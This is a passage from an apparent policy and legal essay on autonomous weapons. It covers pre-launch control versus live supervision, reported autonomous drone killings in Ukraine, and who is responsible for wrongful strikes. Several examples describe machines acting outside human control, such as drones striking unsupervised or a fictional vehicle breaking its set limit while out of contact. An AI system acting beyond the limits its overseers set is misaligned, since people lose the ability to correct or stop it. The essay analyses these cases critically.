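| 4 square kilometres | 28% | 86% | Over 99% |

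Real traffic is less random than this, and the weapon may correctly ignore a vehicle that appears. But the table shows why a weapon that is fairly safe for ten minutes may not be safe for an afternoon.

### The commander's decision to launch

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue on legal grounds that decisions made before launch can replace live supervision, in reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They accept that software is unlikely to make the subjective judgements the law requires in the foreseeable future, such as how much civilian harm would be excessive. But they think people can make these judgements earlier, when programming the weapon and perhaps again when adjusting its settings. The "decisive juncture" comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle.

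For example, a programmer could set the maximum number of civilian deaths acceptable for destroying a tank. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a limit of one would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the weapon's estimate exceeded the limit, it would not fire. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, and nobody could change the setting, the commander could not deploy the weapon. More advanced software might use a higher limit for a group of tanks, or for a tank heading towards the front.

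They would handle doubt about a target in a similar way. The software would lower its estimated probability that a figure was a combatant if the figure was the size of a child, and raise it if the figure was firing a weapon. The programmer would set the level of doubt at which the weapon must not attack.

Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that even a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters may be lawful where there are no civilians. They compare it to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, which were too inaccurate to use lawfully against cities but could be used against troops in open desert. Such a weapon would have to be limited to a set area, and arguably to a set period, because few places are always free of civilians.

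Under their account, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if an available weapon under human control would probably harm fewer civilians, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. The commander may also have to send a reconnaissance drone first if it could narrow down where the enemy is.

However, a preset limit on civilian deaths is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of how many civilians are nearby. If its sensors cannot detect a family in a cellar, it will count no civilians there. Schmitt and Thurnher also concede that the longer a weapon operates after it was last programmed, the less reasonable the decision to launch it generally becomes.

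### Control spread through an organisation

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, Merel Ekelhof argues that control is spread across several people, and thinks it is a mistake to look for it in one person at one moment. In Ekelhof's account of a night air strike, which Umbrello retells, the pilot never sees the military compound and makes no legal analysis during the flight, but intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already checked the target.

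This describes ordinary bombing well, but it only partly supports launching a weapon that finds its own targets. The staff Ekelhof describes could divide up the work because they were all working on the same compound. If a drone selects a lorry an hour after launch, none of the staff has considered that lorry. Adding planners doesn't change this, although they can make the drone less likely to find the wrong sort of lorry.

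Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, extends the idea to the weapon's designers. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she imagines an armed drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that it will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests permission to attack. Its operators are still deliberating with one second left, when it attacks and kills six civilians. Trabucco thinks it is wrong to ask only whether the operator had control, because designers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour and a planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas.

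Her example shows how much a design decision can matter. Someone allowed the drone to strike if the operator didn't respond. If it had required the operator's approval, the civilians would have survived, even though the operator would have been just as slow.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control of a weapon among developers, commanders and operators. Developers select the training data and design the interface. Commanders can confine the weapon to an area, a category of target or a period of time. Operators guide it, observe it and end its attacks. The article says operators may have the least control of the three groups, but it still calls them the final safeguard. A drone with no radio link lacks that safeguard. The article supports doing more before launch, but it does not show that this can replace live supervision.

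### Certification instead of control

The engineer Mary Cummings, who helped run the experiments with Tomahawk missiles and four simulated drones, proposed in 2019 that "meaningful human certification" should replace meaningful human control. She doubted that people under time pressure could reliably prevent mistakes. She wanted people to certify the choice of target at the strategic level, and to certify a weapon's design only if tests showed that the weapon performed better than humans.

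This would give an inspector something to measure, but it could take a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the enemy changes its camouflage, or the manufacturer updates the software, the testers may have to start again. Just Security also argues that no testing programme can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

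A certificate also describes how a type of weapon performs over many attacks. A commander can learn from it that the software recognises tanks well, but not whether a family has stopped beside a particular tank.

### Whether machines could obey the law better than soldiers

If a machine detected such things itself, losing contact with it would matter less. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. He designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against coded rules and blocks any that break one.

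Arkin's case rests partly on how badly human soldiers behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it doesn't need to protect itself. It could therefore hold its fire until someone shot at it, which would remove much of the doubt about who was a combatant.

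People also make honest mistakes. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the American fighter pilots who shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown close enough to look at the helicopters but still mistook them for Iraqi ones.

Human Rights Watch replied that robots would also lack compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians. It added that a dictator could use robots against the population without fearing that they would change sides. Schmitt and Thurnher answered that emotions have also led people to commit atrocities. This is true, but it doesn't address the point about a dictator, who could order robots built without an ethical governor.

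Sharkey objected on technical grounds, writing that a machine could detect with its sensors that "something resembles a human, but little else". Software has since become much better at recognising objects, but a picture may not be enough to tell a fighter from someone like the man in Sharkey's example, who was protecting his goats.

Arkin's argument works well against anyone who demands that machines be perfect, because soldiers are not. But he compares real soldiers with a machine that nobody has yet shown to be reliable in war. Arkin himself supported a moratorium until such machines could meet the required standard. His argument also depends on armies wanting a cautious robot. An army that buys cheap drones to crash into the enemy may not want them to wait for someone to shoot first.

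### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that insisting on human control gives up the advantages of autonomy. They propose giving machines orders modelled on mission command, a military practice in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and subordinates decide how to do it. The machines would act within limits that people have set and tested. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from Devitt, who proposed in 2023 that commanders authorise a weapon's actions in advance, much as patients leave instructions for future medical care.

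Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows it down, adding 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to send a message but has no signal, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message later and approves.

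This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance, because the soldier might die while it waits, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A commander can approve a detour afterwards but can't undo a mistaken attack. Pre-launch control also depends on the weapon keeping to its limits when nobody can reach it, and the vehicle broke its limit while out of contact. An armed version would instead need to stop attacking if it lost contact and met a situation its orders didn't cover.

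Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot take part in the mutual trust that mission command depends on. They think a commander's confidence in a well-tested machine can be enough. This may be true for choosing a route, but their example does not test whether it is true for choosing whom to kill.

### The drone swarm near Bakhmut

The story of the Bakhmut swarm comes from a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises the article: a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry said that a test two years earlier had involved drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, this was the drone maker Kokhanovskyy, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian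 embassy.

PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* adds that Kokhanovskyy's current company took no part in the test, though he says he has first-hand information. He says the quadcopters flew to a chosen area near the front and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which AI took over. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* reports that they killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry.

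Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* treated autonomous killings of soldiers as established, while ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) called them a weapons producer's claim. ntv's wording is better, because these reports rest on the word of one man who works in the drone business. His story is plausible, since small drones and the computers to run image recognition were easy to buy by 2024, but it does not establish what the software could recognise or how anyone counted the dead.

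If Kokhanovskyy is right, the test had some of the limits that supporters of pre-launch control want. The drones had a set area, there were only ten of them, and a quadcopter's battery rarely lasts an hour. But he said that "everything that will be found there" would be dead, so there seems to have been no limit on target type. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013 that no country was contemplating weapons without restrictions such as a limited area or type of target. The swarm had the area limit, which was almost the only restriction on what it could attack.

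That might have been enough to protect civilians if the planners had good evidence that none were there. It would not have protected soldiers who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the law also forbids attacking them. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2023, also near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The pilots, who were watching him on video, guided him to their lines. Drones that attack everything in an area would have killed him.

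### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because investigators had the wreckage. The New York Times reported their findings on 24 August 2026. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the Ukrainian military and its investigators examined debris from this and several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI make the final choice of target.

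Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI, with object-recognition software that was unencrypted and still readable. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) notes that the system could operate without parts for remote piloting. If the drone had no such parts, nobody could have been steering it when it crashed. However, the investigators belong to one side in the war, and the software can show what the drone was able to look for but not necessarily what it saw that day.

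Accounts also differ on what the operators chose. Help Net Security writes that they sent the drone towards an area and the AI selected the object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but also that they chose a category of target. If the operators picked the tanks at that station, they selected the target and the software only had to find it, but if they picked propane tanks in general, the software selected the target.

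Yildirim (2026) reports in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. A limit on target type could not have saved them, because the drone would have hit the same wall on its way to a tank. Proper testing might have revealed that it could not fly safely between buildings, and keeping an experimental weapon out of a city would have saved them.

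Under Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, which judges such an attack by decisions made before launch, the commander would find it very hard to justify sending an experimental drone into a city after objects that civilians use every day. Whether anyone is legally liable for the deaths is a separate question. But even a clear verdict against the commander would come only after the people near the wall had been killed.

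### What can change after launch

The main objection to relying on earlier decisions goes like this:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends partly on facts that can change after launch, such as who is near the target and whether the enemy has surrendered.
2. Attackers have a duty to take feasible precautions, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
3. If the weapon is out of contact, nobody can notice a change or call off the attack.
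4. Decisions made before launch therefore cannot do everything that live supervision can.

Hardly anyone disputes that the facts behind a decision made before launch can change before the weapon attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a weapon whose settings depend on a study of local people's daily habits. The study may be out of date by the time of the attack.

People who think decisions made before launch can replace live supervision would dispute what the duty of precaution requires. "Feasible" precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, and nobody can recall a drone that has no working link. On this view, the commander fulfils the duty by deciding carefully whether to launch. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it could give armies a reason to buy drones without links, because their crews would then have fewer duties after launch. Schmitt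 and Thurnher's rule about choosing the less harmful weapon partly prevents this, but it does not help if the army has bought only drones without links.

Even if nobody can notice a change after launch, the weapon itself might detect it. A drone might look for people near a tank and hold its fire if it detected any. This precaution would work even without a radio link, but the drone would respond only to changes that its designers had foreseen and its sensors could detect. The pilots who saw the Russian soldier gesturing could recognize a surrender without being told beforehand what form it would take.

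Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that after a jammed mission, it may be impossible to check what the drones saw or attacked. Planners then can't learn from mistakes either. A crew that launches fifty drones over a month without finding out what they hit learns little from those launches. The drones could store a recording, but the explosion would often destroy it.

The objection is therefore right that preparation cannot fully replace live supervision. It is less clear how much is lost by relying on preparation in a particular attack, because that depends on how much could change before the weapon strikes.

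### Which limits answer the objection

Keeping an attack short reduces the risk from almost any change after launch, because people and vehicles can move only so far in five minutes. It doesn't correct mistakes planners made before launch. If they wrongly believe a village is empty, even a two-minute attack can kill its inhabitants.

Restricting a weapon to empty areas addresses the risk to civilians more directly. Trabucco mentions most of the sea, along with uninhabited deserts and forests. Fishing boats, herders and refugees sometimes cross these places, so the area limit works best with a time limit and a recent check that the area is empty.

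The weapon also has to determine its position accurately to stay inside its boundary. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the link to the operator, and recommend that drones also carry inertial navigation, which estimates their position from their own movements. These estimates usually get worse over time. An enemy who jams the operator's link may therefore also make it harder for the weapon to stay inside the boundary that was supposed to make the link unnecessary, which is another reason to keep flights short.

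Limiting a weapon to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and air-defence radars, also helps, because the weapon does not have to determine how an object is being used. A lorry or a propane tank may be a military objective only because of how the enemy is using it, and that use can end while the drone is in the air. Even with this limit, a tank's crew may surrender or civilians may walk past it.

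This limit would exclude people as targets, because whether someone may be attacked can depend on what they are doing at that moment. It would rule out an attack like the one Kokhanovskyy described, and an attack on propane tanks at a petrol station. It would also make the weapons less useful militarily, since much of the fighting in Ukraine is against small groups of infantry.

Limits set before launch can partly make up for each other's gaps. A live supervisor has little to do when a drone spends ten minutes looking for warships in a part of the sea that a patrol aircraft has just searched. But if the drone spends that time looking for armed men in a town, the supervisor has a great deal to do, and no setting the crew could choose beforehand would change that.

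### Mines and long-range missiles

Armies have long used weapons without live supervision. Russian mines, for example, had been killing Ukrainians for years with nobody watching before a drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe those three deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which can be true only if deaths from mines are not counted.

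A mine threatens a tiny area for a very long time, which is nearly the reverse of a loitering drone. Multiplying area by time gives a crude comparison. A mine that explodes when someone comes within a metre covers about 3 square metres, so over ten years its exposure is roughly 0.3 square kilometre-hours. A drone that searches one square kilometre for half an hour has an exposure of 0.5. Unlike a mine, the drone may be able to avoid attacking civilians, but people can fence off a minefield if they know where it is.

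Governments have responded to mines mainly by limiting how long they last or banning them. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. The 1997 Ottawa convention bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. The history of mines is therefore a poor argument for trusting pre-launch decisions in general, although it supports strict time limits.

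Long-range missiles are a better precedent. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the AGM-129A, an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At about 500 miles an hour, it would have taken four hours to fly that far. It is an odd example because it carried a nuclear warhead, so a few cars passing near the target would have made little difference to the harm it did. But crews have also fired conventional cruise missiles at targets an hour or more away. People chose the building before launch, and it would still be there when the missile arrived, though they could not know who would be inside.

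The US Navy still wanted to be able to redirect its Tomahawks in flight, partly because plans can change during an hour's flight. A drone that chooses its own target needs a link that lets people redirect it even more than a Tomahawk does.

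## Who is responsible when the supervisor could not have intervened

If a drone loses contact with its crew and then kills the wrong people, the crew had no way to stop it, so they did not fail to do so. A person watching a weapon may be just as helpless. Suppose a warship's close-in gun, in automatic mode, signals that it is about to fire at an approaching object. The sailor at the console has three seconds to press the stop switch, about as long as a gun's crew gets against a fast missile first seen at 10 km. The gun fires while the sailor is still trying to identify the object, which turns out to be a helicopter taking engineers to an oil platform.

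"Who is responsible?" could be a question about any of these:

| Kind of responsibility | Who bears it | What it usually depends on | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | People, and perhaps organisations | What they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently | Censure, a duty to explain |
| Criminal liability | Individuals | A forbidden act or omission, with a guilty state of mind | Punishment |
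| State responsibility | States | A breach of international law by people acting for the state | Reparation, assurances that it won't happen again |

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a worry about the first two kinds. A machine may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

### Sparrow's argument

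The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned this worry into an argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, flown by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or revenge for destroyed robots. His argument runs:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
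2. The programmers cannot justly answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it cannot either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimum of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he argues, we treat them "like vermin", and their families never learn who killed them or why. He allows for occasional accidents and condemns only weapons that make such deaths typical. But people in a war zone probably care more about surviving than about who would take the blame. If replacing soldiers with machines cut wrongful deaths from 50 to 10, keeping the soldiers would mean 40 more wrongful deaths. Sparrow could reply that armies with no fear of prosecution would grow careless, so deaths would rise above 10. That may be true, but it is a prediction, and heavy penalties on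 states might also keep armies careful.

Sparrow would blame negligent programmers. But he thinks responsibility passes to the user if the programmers warned that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and that nobody can blame them for the weapon's choices if they could neither predict nor control them. He compares the programmers to the parents of grown-up children. The comparison is weak because parents don't design their children as weapons, test them and sell them. Engineers who cannot predict a particular mistake can often estimate how often such mistakes will happen, and they decide to release the weapon anyway.

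Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that miss, but he thinks it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible once a machine really chooses its own targets. Yet unpredictability is a reason not to launch a weapon, so a commander who launches an unpredictable one seems more to blame. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, whom adults do not fully control but who are too young to be held responsible for what they do. In 2012, however, the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting and using child soldiers. He was held responsible for using them, though not for each thing they did. Much of the dispute over Sparrow's argument is about whether it is likewise enough to hold a commander responsible for launching an autonomous weapon, but not for each thing it does.

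Other critics look for responsibility elsewhere in the armed forces. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that several people in the chain of command can share it, so they may be responsible together even if none of them is solely responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be held responsible, but suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. The families would then know who had accepted responsibility. But volunteering would not make that person guilty, just as agreeing to pay for a broken window does not mean you broke it.

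The premise about the machine is the hardest to dispute. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that no foreseeable machine could suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative. Courts punish corporations, which don't suffer either. But fining a company or revoking its licence affects the people who run it, as Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, whereas reprogramming a weapon deters nobody.

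Sparrow's argument therefore applies only to a machine that is independent enough to take the decision away from people but not independent enough to be guilty. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that his argument depends on an incoherent assumption, and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The ship's gun is not such a machine, whether or not one is possible, because it compares speeds and directions with limits that people have set. Sparrow himself wrote that existing weapons were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument does not excuse the captain or the designers for the helicopter.

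### The moral crumple zone

The sailor may face the opposite problem of too much blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and engineers had designed the misleading control room.

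Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the interface discouraged them from correcting those mistakes.

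Elish notes that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot counts as the only faulty part of the system. A navy could certify the ship's gun in the same way because it always gives three seconds' warning.

In her counterexample, people mostly blamed the machine. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians escaped blame partly because the screen had shown that no dose had been delivered, and partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians to the overdoses. The sailor, by contrast, has an alert and a working switch, so it is easy to say afterwards that the sailor should have acted.

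Elish's cases concern public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. Operators in a crumple zone are also sometimes at fault. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to recognise her and the car's own emergency braking was switched off, but the safety driver had apparently been streaming a television show. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. The clearest military example of a crumple zone is probably the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not aborting a missile in flight.

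### Blaming the sailor

A pilot on a collision course needs about ten seconds to respond. The gun's log would show an alert and a working switch that nobody pressed in the three seconds available, and an investigator might still think that was plenty of time.

The navy could test whether the sailor was careless by putting 50 trained sailors in front of the same display in a simulator and showing them both the helicopter and incoming missiles. If only two of them stopped the gun in time for the helicopter and still let it fire at the missiles, the sailor's failure would be weak evidence of carelessness.

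A sailor who was asleep would deserve blame for neglecting the watch, but not for the deaths if an alert sailor would also have failed to prevent them. But a sailor who had followed the helicopter on radar for two minutes and knew what it was would have had a real chance to prevent the deaths, because three seconds is long enough to press a switch.

### What a criminal court would have to find

Criminal liability is harder to establish than moral blame. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, a crime generally requires intent and knowledge. According to Spadaro, the court's appeals judges have interpreted this to require virtual certainty about what will happen. In the case of another Congolese militia leader, Germain Katanga, the court declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and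 Accountability* (2025) explains.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone into a town and it kills civilians. What the commander believed beforehand makes all the difference:

- If the commander was virtually certain that it would attack civilians, Article 30 is satisfied.
- If the commander thought there was a one-in-five chance and went ahead, that is recklessness, which is not enough at the ICC. It may be enough for a national court applying the First Additional Protocol, which criminalises "wilful" attacks on civilians, a word that lawyers have interpreted as including recklessness.
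- If the commander never considered the risk, that is at most negligence, and neither treaty makes it a war crime.

Even if the standard of fault were lowered to include recklessness, people working with machines would often not meet it, because automation changes what they perceive and understand, according to research by the lawyer Marta Bo summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. An officer who trusts a system too much may never notice a risk and so cannot have consciously accepted it, which could in effect make automation bias a defence.

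Supervisors are harder still to prosecute, because they are accused of failing to act. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers an operator who fails to stop a weapon, programmed to attack tanks, from hitting a bus full of civilians. The treaties describe war crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Most national laws also punish people who had a duty to act and didn't, but the drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the effect of that deletion.

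Even where an omission can be a crime, the accused must have been able to do what the law required. This requirement protects the sailor, who had a switch but too little time to decide. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo concludes that nobody would be accountable for some unlawful attacks if people were unable to supervise, intervene and stop an attack. She therefore proposes a treaty obligation to keep that ability.

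### Why the commander may escape too

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not commit themselves. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if:

1. the commander had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime or were about to;
2. the commander knew about it or should have known; and
3. the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or report it.

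Command responsibility may seem to close the gap because its "should have known" standard is lower than intent. Some lawyers have proposed treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. Spadaro rejects that proposal because effective control means authority over people, whom a commander can train, discipline and hand over for prosecution.

The doctrine also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the sailor is innocent because three seconds was too short to intervene, the captain had no crime to prevent and is not liable under the doctrine either. The captain could still be guilty of a crime of their own, but only if they had the necessary intent.

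Spadaro argues that the first accident puts everyone involved on notice, and that a commander may then have to withdraw the weapon until somebody fixes it. This works well for a ship's gun, whose crew will soon learn that they have shot down a helicopter, but less well for drones that fly without a link and destroy themselves, because a commander may never learn what they hit and so may never be on notice.

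### Answering for the launch

Defenders of the existing law reply that there is no responsibility gap, because whoever deploys a weapon without adequate grounds is already answerable. Schmitt and Thurnher, for example, focus on the commander's decision to send the weapon into battle. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the attack is legally the user's act, even if the weapon attacks something the user did not intend. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the idea that some mistakes in war must always go unaccounted for, with or without AI.

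This reply is convincing as a claim about moral blame. The commander who sent an experimental drone into Zaporizhzhia cannot avoid blame by pointing out that the drone was out of contact, since flying it that way was part of the plan. If a commander had excellent grounds for a launch and something unforeseeable happened, the deaths may be a true accident, as they could be with any weapon.

The reply is weaker in criminal law. Failing to take precautions breaches the law of armed conflict, but neither the Rome Statute nor the First Additional Protocol makes it a crime. International judges have sometimes treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, which would help convict someone who released drones into a crowded town knowing that they would attack everyone there. A commander who was merely careless could face military discipline or charges under national law, but probably not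 a conviction for a war crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly argues that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a jammed drone kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

### States and manufacturers

State responsibility avoids many of these difficulties. It has two basic elements, a breach of an international obligation and a link between that breach and the state (SIPRI 2022). The general rules don't require proof that any individual was at fault, so nobody has to decide whether the sailor, the captain or a naval engineer was most to blame. They also cover failures to train crews or review weapons, as well as attacks.

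States still disagree about responsibility for accidents. The United States holds that unintended harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of the law of armed conflict. Switzerland says that states remain responsible for unlawful harm that their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunctions. A state may also pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655.

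Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that do not depend on individual intent. He proposes enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He criticises the Geneva experts' report for giving companies no responsibility. SIPRI notes that under the current rules, a private developer's conduct counts as the state's only in certain circumstances, such as when the developer acts under the state's direction or control.

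His argument about states is the stronger of the two, because a government can choose how to test a weapon and where to send it, and can afford to compensate victims. He goes too far in calling the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice an obsolete legal fiction, since people still chose to launch the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Holding manufacturers liable would reach people whom the other rules miss and give them a reason to fix known faults. But a company could argue that the army ignored its instructions, and the records that would settle this are often secret. American courts already protect contractors from many claims over design defects if they followed the government's specifications and warned it of known dangers.

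### When a supervisor makes responsibility less clear

Suppose two ships have identical guns, except that only the second ship's gun has a stop switch and a three-second warning. Each gun shoots down a helicopter near an oil platform. On both ships, investigators will ask why the captain left the gun in automatic mode there and why its designers let it fire at something so slow. On the second ship, they can also ask why the sailor didn't press the switch. The sailor can truthfully answer that there wasn't time. But the captain can claim to have relied on the sailor, and the manufacturer can point out that it provided a way to stop the gun. The switch didn't prevent the accident, but it lets the captain and the manufacturer, who had more control than the sailor, shift blame to the sailor.

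Adding a supervisor can therefore make responsibility less clear, even if the supervisor has to give approval. Sparrow noticed that when a fighter pilot relies on a computer to label the aircraft on a screen, the pilot makes the final decision, but somebody else may be responsible for the label. The officers who approved targets in Iran seem to have been in a similar position, relying on databases that other people had failed to update.

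If the sailor instead had two minutes, a camera and clear authority to stop the gun, failing to stop it would be the sailor's own fault, and a court would be dealing with someone who could have acted. Opinio Juris' *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) argues that any account of human control must ensure that people can foresee and influence what happens, because criminal responsibility depends on both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition similarly requires someone who understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

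A navy could avoid much of the confusion by deciding before deployment who is responsible for what. If tests show that crews can rarely stop a mistaken attack within the veto window, the captain who selects automatic mode should be responsible for that choice, and the orders should state this. The gun's log should record what the display showed and when, and whether anyone pressed the switch. Otherwise an investigator might conclude that the sailor had three seconds to react, when the screen took two of them to show where the helicopter was.

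## How much human control governments and treaty proposals require

No treaty sets a minimum for how much control the crew of an automatic gun must have. Armed forces follow national policies instead, and a navy can specify in its orders who is responsible for such a gun. Diplomats have discussed common rules in Geneva since 2014, at first informally and since 2017 in the Group of Governmental Experts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Governments on all sides accept that people must stay in control of weapons or exercise judgement over them, but they disagree about what that control consists of and whether to make it law.

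### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its main rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not mean that the United States requires a person in the loop, although many people think it does. American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling it. A commander who sends a drone to look for enemy radars in one valley for an hour may have exercised enough judgement under the directive, even if nobody can call the drone back.

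The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. The directive also includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator can stop before they do an unacceptable amount of damage.

The 2023 version of the directive changed the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator". Sari points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the operator must still be human.

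The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, and they also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Status feedback might have helped the Patriot officer in 2003 who ordered launchers to be ready without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode. But none of the requirements specifies how long the operator must have to act. A stop switch with a clear procedure meets the last one even if the operator has only one second to veto an attack. Only the definition of a supervised weapon implies that the operator must be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable, and it doesn't specify how much damage that is.

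The directive also limits what weapons may do when nobody is watching them. Autonomous weapons must stay within the time and area their commanders intended, and must end the engagement or ask for new instructions if they cannot. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link must not start choosing its own targets.

Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before the department formally develops it and again before fielding it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

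Operator-supervised weapons don't need the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects, not people. In 2023 the department extended this exemption to the supervised defence of some uncrewed vehicles. A gun like Phalanx therefore doesn't need the senior review, but it must still meet the rules on design, testing and interfaces.

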